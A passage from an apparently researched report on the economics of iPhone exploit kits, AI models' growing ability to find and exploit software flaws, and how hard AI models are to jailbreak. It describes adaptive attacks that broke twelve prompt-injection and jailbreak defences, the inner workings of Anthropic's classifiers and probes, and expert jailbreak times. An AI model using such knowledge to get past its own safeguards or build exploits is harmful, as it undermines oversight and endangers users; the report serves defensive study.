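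Applying the consumer rate to every iPhone would give about 1.7 million infected phones, but that is a very rough guess. People who scan their phones may be unusually worried or careful. Cole would say only that iVerify had scanned hundreds of thousands of phones, so the rate is probably based on a few hundred infections. iVerify also sells protection against these attacks.

The rate had been higher in December 2024, when iVerify reported 2.5 Pegasus infections per 1,000 phones. The drop doesn't mean spies have become less active, because many of the people who scanned their phones in 2024 had a particular reason to fear spyware, and the number of ordinary users has since quadrupled. Cole had expected the growth in ordinary users to lower the rate in 2026, but it held fairly steady, apparently because criminals had started infecting them.

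The attacks continued into December. On November 30, WhatsApp announced that it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). Days earlier, Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging app Telegram, had written that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale". Neither company named the exploits, but The Hacker News considers Coruna and DarkSword likely.

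### What a leak does to the cost test

Coruna's 42,000 victims give a sense of how much difference it makes to criminals when a leak spares them D, the development cost. In this table, the $5 million is an invented figure for what it would cost to build such a kit, since Cole says only that it took "millions":

| How the criminals get their exploits | Fixed cost | Cost per phone, over 42,000 phones |
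|---|---|---|
| Build a kit like Coruna | $5 million | about $119 |
| Pay what Operation Zero paid for eight stolen tools | $1.3 million | about $31 |
| Download a leaked kit | close to zero | close to zero |

Even $119 doesn't look prohibitive if the average victim has some cryptocurrency to steal. But criminals had reasons not to build a kit themselves years ago. They would have needed some of the few people able to build a full iPhone exploit chain, who can earn a great deal legally. They would also have had to spend the $5 million before they knew whether the kit would work, and an update could have ruined the investment before they had reached enough phones. A leaked kit removes most of that risk, because someone else has already shown that it works.

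The other costs have fallen too. In *MoldyRoost* (2026), Roshan and Stein describe the advertising operation in the last row of the timeline, which they linked to more than 480 web domains between May and November 2026. Others wrote the exploit kits, and the operation's skill was in buying ads, hiding the harmful pages from inspectors, and sending each phone an exploit suited to its version of iOS. Its software recorded which sales channel had produced each stolen wallet, so the operators could see which ads were worth paying for.

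Parker (2026) points out in *Half-Click Attacks* that ordinary advertising tools can limit an ad to certain phones and versions of iOS, so an attacker can avoid paying to reach people the exploit won't work on. iVerify recorded a version of DarkSword in an Instagram ad that attacked the phone as soon as the ad loaded, without a tap. In the cost test, targeting ads by phone and iOS version raises p, the chance of success, and lowers the attacker's cost per compromised phone.

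Leaks also have a downside for attackers, because wide use gives researchers more chances to collect the exploits. Google obtained all of Coruna only after criminals had put it on a very large number of websites and left a version online with its internal names readable. Once researchers have the exploits, the original owner loses any that depended on a flaw Apple didn't know about. The criminals can keep using them against old phones, so they have little reason to be careful.

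### Did the iPhone's defences fail?

Neither kit was reported to work on a fully updated iPhone when Google published its reports. Apple had fixed all six of DarkSword's flaws by iOS 26.3. The original versions of Coruna and DarkSword work only up to iOS 17.2.1 and 18.7, and the first iPhones with MIE, which uses memory tagging, came with iOS 26. The kits therefore provide no evidence about whether memory tagging has made such attacks uneconomic.

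Newer exploits may change this. Roshan and Stein found that the advertising operation's leaked code includes an option for phones already protected against DarkSword and another for iOS 26.3. The exploit file for iOS 26.3 was missing, so they couldn't confirm that it worked.

Coruna also stops if a phone is in Lockdown Mode or its user is browsing privately. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, told CyberScoop that the avoidance of Lockdown Mode was strong validation of Apple's defences. It may be, since Lockdown Mode switches off some of the browser features that exploits rely on. But private browsing is meant to keep a person's history off the phone and isn't a defence against memory errors, so the developers were probably also avoiding cautious people, who might notice an attack and report it. An attacker with millions of easier targets loses very little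 by skipping them.

The bigger failure was that many people didn't update. Up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18 in March 2026. Cole gave several reasons, including that people disliked the new version's appearance and AI features. Apple had made fixes for Coruna available on older versions of iOS, but it hadn't yet done the same for DarkSword on iOS 18. People who wanted the security fixes had to accept the new design too, and many evidently preferred to wait.

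WhatsApp's rule gives iPhone users a much stronger reason to update. WhatsApp will log people out if it detects signs of an attack, and won't let them back in until they install a newer iOS. New accounts will need one too. A phone maker can offer an update, but an app people use every day can make refusing it very inconvenient. If the rule works, it will reduce N, the number of phones an old exploit can reach, for every exploit Apple has already fixed.

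### Criminals use whatever pays

The criminals who adopted these kits still used scams. The websites that spread Coruna pretended to be financial services, and one imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The deception brought in victims, and the exploit meant the criminals didn't have to persuade them to hand over their passwords.

Other groups choose between the two automatically. The Hacker News describes a campaign called DeadTag, in which attackers bought expired web domains that many sites still loaded for analytics or advertising, then sold the traffic to other criminals. Visitors with iPhones could be sent Coruna or DarkSword, while others ended up on scam sites.

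On November 16, 2026, attackers hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations. According to Roshan and Stein, the attackers used the scripts to copy payment card details, replace cryptocurrency addresses with their own, and attack iPhones with the same two kits. Hijacking the scripts cost the same with or without the exploits, so a free kit was an easy way to make more money from the visitors.

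The same exploits are also used for espionage. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers a Ukrainian government report on Russian attacks on the phones of soldiers and officials, for both spying and money. The attackers' tools included DarkSword.

These cases suggest that criminals did switch to other methods when exploits became expensive, and that many would switch back if exploits became cheap. Defences had made iPhone exploits too expensive for criminals to build, and most still can't afford to build them, but criminals could afford to use exploits that somebody else had built.

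### Flaws that stopped being useful to anyone

A few narrow kinds of memory error have become nearly useless to every attacker, including governments.

One kind involves null pointers, which have the value zero and mean "this points to nothing". If the kernel uses one by mistake, it reads from address zero, where an ordinary program could once put data chosen by an attacker. Linux and Windows now stop ordinary programs from using the lowest addresses. Programmers still make the mistake, but an attacker can usually only use it to cause a crash.

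Another kind of error involves the templates that C programs use to print text. A rarely used feature let a template write to memory. If a program mistakenly used an outsider's text as the template, that person could change the program's data. Microsoft turned the feature off by default in its C library, and compilers began warning programmers about the mistake. Attackers can still use some of these errors to read memory, but where the feature is off, they have lost the easy way to write to it.

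Both changes caused little disruption because hardly any legitimate program needed what they removed. By 2020, the same was true of removing Flash, because websites had other ways to show video. Defenders have had a much harder time with features that everybody uses. Phone software needs pointers, and people expect fast JavaScript in their browsers, so Coruna and DarkSword could both start with a memory error in the code that handles web pages.

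Apple offers a $1 million bounty for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts, and $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks programs before a Mac runs them. In October 2025, Apple said no one had demonstrated a successful exploit in either category. Given the size of the bounties, this is fairly good evidence that both attacks are very difficult, though anyone who had found one might have sold it to someone else for more.

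## Does AI make exploits cheap again?

Much of the cost that software defences imposed on attackers was for skilled labour, such as adapting an attack to each program or building a full chain of iPhone exploits. Few people can do this work. If an AI model can do it for the price of some computing time, the development cost (D in the cost test) could fall a long way even though every defence still works as designed.

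### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first shared it only with organisations that would use it to secure software, under Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so each exploit was only one part of the chain needed to compromise a real user.

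The team also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five, where five means complete control over what the program runs next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single level three. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Any company that makes its models better at programming should therefore expect something similar.

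The costs are what matter most for the cost test:

| Task | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | a 27-year-old flaw that lets outsiders crash a machine, and several dozen other findings |
| Search FFmpeg, a video library, several hundred runs | about $10,000 | several important flaws |
| Build an exploit from one published Linux flaw | under $1,000 | full control of the machine, in half a day |
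| Build an exploit from two published Linux flaws | under $2,000 | full control of the machine, in under a day |

The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The hypothetical gang in the cost test made $200 per target, so it needed more than 10,000 targets to recover a development cost of $2 million. If it could find a flaw for $20,000 and build the exploit for $2,000, it would need just over 110. This estimate favours the attacker, because the two Linux exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and they need a setting that most hardened machines switch off. But even if the cost were ten times higher, the gang would need only 1,100 targets. Programs with a few thousand users, which attackers used to leave alone, start to look worthwhile.

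Writing exploits also takes less skill now. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### Measuring the jump

Anthropic was describing its own product, and some people suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and building exploits for known flaws as separate skills.

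The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about two to three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit development was real.

It was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious published flaws from 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI found that by June the monthly count was more than 3.5 times the record from before the announcement. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to Project Glasswing, and many more people had started looking. With the same funding, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

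The best evidence for that view comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. The quality of its reports does seem better, because Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by building an exploit for it, which leaves people with fewer false alarms to check.

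The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models. In its first comparison, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour almost a fifth of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

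AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure their limits.

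These scores are weaker evidence about defences than they seem. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the attacker started with some access already. ExploitGym, one of the newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, switches off the standard mitigations. ExploitBench, another of the newer benchmarks, is closer to what a real attacker faces because it keeps the mitigations on and uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

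On September 1, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Astra might have seen the flaws used in the benchmark during training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 that V8's developers had disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

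OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the overall goal. The test results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Ordinary users get a more restricted version.

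Restricting access gains some time, though perhaps not much. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that work mainly by making exploitation tedious to become considerably weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly and in many copies at once. Other mitigations impose a hard barrier that extra work alone won't overcome. The researchers name two that they expect to remain important: non-executable memory and the randomisation of the kernel's addresses.

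A simple way to tell the two apart is to imagine an attacker with unlimited patience but no new flaw. If patience is enough, the defence was tedium. Most of the earlier defences turn out to be a mixture:

| Defence | Hard barrier | Tedium |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | a plain overflow can't reach the return address without the secret | looking for other data worth overwriting |
| Non-executable memory | the processor won't run injected instructions | building the attack from the program's own code |
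| Address randomisation on 64-bit systems | addresses stay unknown until the attacker finds a leak | fitting the exploit to each version of the program |
| Loose control-flow integrity | very little | finding permitted code fragments that do something useful |
| Precise control-flow integrity with a shadow stack | hijacked returns, and nearly all hijacked calls | designing a data-only attack for each program |
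| Memory tagging | overflows into neighbouring objects | looking for flaws that tags don't catch |
| Rust | most memory errors aren't there to exploit | searching the unsafe blocks and the C code around them |

Non-executable memory is a debatable example of a hard barrier, since attackers can reuse the program's own code instead of injecting their own. The barrier comes from combining it with address randomisation.

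AI may weaken precise control-flow integrity with a shadow stack more than other defences, because attackers have to tailor each attack to the program, and a model makes that work much easier.

Unlike other tedious work, guessing crashes something on the victim's machine each time a guess is wrong, and an AI model can't make those crashes less noticeable. A four-bit memory tag still stops 15 of 16 blind guesses, however clever the attacker is. If a server shuts down after five crashes, a model gets the same five tries as anyone else.

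The results on Linux fit the distinction quite well. Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. It did much better from an ordinary account on the machine, where it built nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or sometimes four flaws.

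On FreeBSD, a related operating system, it took complete control of a file server over the internet through a 17-year-old stack overflow. Two of the oldest defences were missing. The kernel's code sat at a predictable address, and FreeBSD used a weaker compiler setting that leaves the canary out of some functions, including the vulnerable one. A person reading the code might have assumed the canary was there and given the flaw a low priority.

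Rust and other memory-safe languages also held up, except, as before, in unsafe code. Mythos Preview found a memory error in the unsafe code of a virtual machine manager written in one of these languages, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

However, a barrier that requires a second flaw is hard to pass only if second flaws are hard to find. In the local Linux exploits, a model found both the leak and the memory error that an attacker needs to get past address randomisation. AI therefore weakens defences that rely on tedium by doing the tedious work, and weakens some hard barriers by finding the second flaw. It does least to weaken defences that remove flaws altogether.

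### What the experts still did

Calif used Mythos Preview to help build a Mac exploit that beat Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). According to Calif, the model helped find both flaws the exploit uses, quickly, because they belonged to known types, and it assisted throughout development. Calif relied on human experts to get past MIE, explaining that the model can attack nearly any problem of a type it has learned, but MIE was new.

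If that is right, a new defence gets some extra protection from being new, and loses it as people publish ways around it. The older defences had little of this protection, because people had published ways around them before most users had the defences.

Calif published the two flaws as a challenge in July, before presenting its own solution. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) reports that an AI agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K3 worked on the challenge for five days and proved it had reached every intermediate goal, but did not gain full control of the machine.

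### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders got the same abilities, and in this case got them first. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find for Firefox 148. By May 22, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

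Fixing them has been much slower, especially in open-source software, where the people responsible are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported the flaws to their maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
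| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining reported flaws, even if no new reports came in. There were also tens of thousands of possible flaws that no outside expert had checked yet.

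Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average presumably covers the quicker fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic withholds the details of unfixed flaws so that attackers can't use them, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each report so others can check it later. It has since released details of many of the flaws whose disclosure period has ended. The counts are still rough. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the dashboard once showed 421 fixes while the detailed list showed 202. Some fixes go unannounced. More than 3,000 of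 the reports went out without an independent check, so a few of the "unfixed" flaws probably aren't flaws.

Companies that own their code have done better. Business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Anthropic's security tool, which ran a model weaker than Mythos Preview. Mozilla could put 271 fixes into one release of its browser, which updates automatically for most users. Apple shipped fixes for both flaws about two months after Calif demonstrated its exploit.

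Even a finished fix creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If half of the users who haven't yet updated do so each week, an attacker who needs two weeks will find a quarter of the users still exposed, while one who needs a day will find 91%, more than three times as many.

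### A finite number of bugs

Mozilla is nevertheless optimistic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all". According to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found every one it had seen. On this view, the model is finding existing mistakes much faster than people could, and there will eventually be none left to find.

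The curl result gives this some support. Epoch AI took it as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but you would also expect it from a program with few flaws left. Still, the result shouldn't be given too much weight, because a new model may find flaws where an older one has stopped finding any. Opus 4.6 had already been through Firefox's code, and a better model found over ten times as many flaws just two versions later.

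The outcome depends on how much overlap there is between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and each side has a model that finds 90 of them. The attacker finds about nine of the ten flaws that the defender misses if the two searches are independent, and none if both models miss the same ten. VulnCheck has seen researchers who use AI report the same flaw separately, so there is at least some overlap. But an attacker needs only one or two flaws that the defender missed, and an attacker with a newer model will probably find them.

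Defenders therefore need to search for flaws first, with a model at least as good as the attacker's, and finish fixing what they find before attackers catch up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) judged within a month that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

Anthropic thinks attackers may benefit more in the short term and defenders in the long term. It cites the precedent of fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they also became a standard part of defence. Developers can also run a model on new code before anyone else sees it. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

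That condition seems right, but developers must also remove bugs faster than they add them, or the stock of bugs won't shrink. Android's experience suggests that writing new code in a memory-safe language makes this far easier. A well-funded browser maker with automatic updates could plausibly meet both conditions within a few years. A volunteer with 50 unread reports may not, and software that nobody maintains can't. If a router's maker has stopped issuing updates, every flaw found in it will stay open for as long as people use it, so making flaws easier to find helps only the attackers.

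## How hard are AI models to jailbreak, and is it getting harder?

An attacker who jailbreaks the public version of an AI model gets much of the cheap skilled labour that companies try to reserve for approved defenders. By late 2025, the time an expert needed to jailbreak the best-defended models had risen from minutes to hours. It hasn't clearly risen further since, and jailbreaks still take far less time on other models and topics.

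### From shared prompts to automated attacks

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, ordinary users found that they could get past its refusals by asking it to play a character with no rules. They wrote these jailbreaks in their spare time and posted the ones that worked, so others could use them with no effort. Companies trained their models to refuse the posted prompts, and users wrote new ones.

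In 2023 researchers began to automate the search for jailbreaks. They borrowed methods from work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it. Algorithms that need little computation find such changes far more reliably than people do. These methods worked less well on language models. One well-known automated attack from 2023 needed 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a single short piece of text, and skilled people still routinely did better by trial and error.

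### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2025 researchers had published many defences for language models, often with excellent test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried much harder to break 12 of these defences than the developers had.

The developers had mostly tested their defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with an automated attack that wasn't designed for any particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Their programs tried an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to choose the next one. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

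| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

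Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

Like a stack canary, MELON depends on keeping a secret from the attacker, in this case an instruction the defender uses in a second run of the model. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

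People again did better than programs. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%, though the human score counts a task as broken if any one competitor broke it.

Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time, so these defences did no better than the rest, though two is a small sample.

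### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

Even an accurate success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 300 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts.

Researchers made a similar mistake with loose control-flow integrity (CFI). In both cases, the developers measured how much a defence blocked, even though an attacker only needs something it allows. The studies of 2014 and 2015 exposed the mistake with attacks built from the jumps that loose CFI still allowed. Nicholas Carlini worked on both the 2015 study and the one on language models.

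The 2015 study went further than the 2025 study in one respect, because it covered even the strictest map a program could follow. Nobody can write down the strictest possible filter for conversations in the same way, so the 2025 study shows only that 12 particular defences failed and that their developers' tests hadn't revealed it. It doesn't establish whether every defence of this sort must fail, which is a more theoretical question.

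Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they deliberately ignored the resources an attack would require and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence in isolation. They still think filters are worth using because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers give a better idea of how much work a sophisticated attacker needs, because Anthropic counted the hours attackers spent.

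### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic published the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household products, and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

To turn the list into training data, Anthropic has a model with no refusal training write many questions and answers of each kind. Software then translates and rephrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The data includes harmless examples because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

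The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as it was being written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate got too high. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared instead of waiting for a check at the end.

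Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Some of these attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but the list was fixed, so the tests with people deserve more weight.

### Five days, then four winners

For the first human test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) invited 405 people to try to break a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people took part, and Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

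Nobody got all ten answers, even when Anthropic accepted answers with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When it required about as much detail as the unprotected model would give, nobody got more than six.

One entry had looked like a winner, but the classifier had worked. An error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

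The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be a usable product. Anthropic made a version that refused fewer of them and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the previous answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

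The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could update them or investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

The 3,700-hour total includes the time of everyone who failed, so the winner found a universal jailbreak in less. The total can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If a jailbreak takes one skilled person 30 hours of sustained work, 170 people who each give up after ten hours will put in 1,700 hours and may find nothing.

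### Checking both sides of the conversation

One classifier checked the request and the other checked the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request.

This improved security but took 50% more computing power than the original pair. A cheap first check brought the cost down in the later versions. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by having people attack them with eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to at least six:

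| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Finds per million attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

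The final system appears almost four times as hard to break as the first, but that estimate is based on a single find. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about one time in seven. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. Together they had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes partway through.

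The time needed to find each jailbreak is less encouraging. Attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the first system, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The only high-risk jailbreak against the final system took 30 hours and didn't work on all eight questions.

No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. Bounty results evidently aren't a reliable guide to what the best attackers can do.

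Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very difficult science questions. The model normally got 74% right, but it got 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions for a long procedure might get past the classifiers and still fail, though the gap between the two jailbreak scores suggests that better jailbreaks could preserve more of the model's ability.

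### Why the cheap check costs so little

As a model writes, it calculates thousands of numbers for each token and normally discards them. The final version's first check, a linear probe, reuses these numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

For a medium-sized model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model as a classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

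Training the probe was harder, because each training conversation had only one label. Two conversations might open with the same innocent chemistry question, but only one might turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic instead gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so the innocent opening hardly counted. It also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

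The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Using both works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Software makers seldom adopted a memory defence that slowed programs by more than about 10%. The new system's overhead is well below that limit, while the 2025 version's was more than double it.

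Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The older figure is uncertain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The fall is about a third when measured against the version of the old design in the table.

### Minutes, then hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published the longest series of test results from outside the AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested.

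Its best-known comparison is between the 10-minute and seven-hour attacks that Davies described. Once ready, the two attacks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%. The second took longer to develop because no published method worked on the newer model, so a new one had to be invented.

Here are those results with the ones that followed in 2026:

| What the Institute tested | Topic | Conditions | Time and result |
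|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | biological misuse | expert used an attack that was already public | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | biological misuse | expert had to develop a new attack | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | cyberattacks | safeguards meant for public use | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, before launch | long cyber tasks | brief first test | progress towards a universal jailbreak |
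| GPT-5.6, several rounds before launch | cyberattacks | live access to the monitor's reasoning and verdicts | a universal jailbreak every round, often within hours |

The time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 42-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to seven hours. If it had kept rising at that rate for another year, it would have passed 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, but the 2026 results are far below that.

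The biology and cyberattack results belong to different series, though. Biology is one of the easier topics to defend, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company can block those questions without annoying many customers. Security engineers, by contrast, routinely ask about software flaws. In one model, the Institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Six hours for cyberattacks may therefore be a considerable achievement, or GPT-5.5 may have had much better cyber safeguards than most models.

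The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Institute couldn't confirm whether the final version held, because OpenAI had set up the test version incorrectly.

The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model also depends on the attacker's tools. If those tools get better, the time can stay the same or fall even while the safeguards improve. In February 2026 AISI announced a way to generate universal jailbreaks automatically against the best-defended systems.

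The Institute's times measure how long an expert takes to make a model comply. They don't show whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

### Eighty years of computing against a few hours of expertise

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models, would have needed about 80 years to do the same work.

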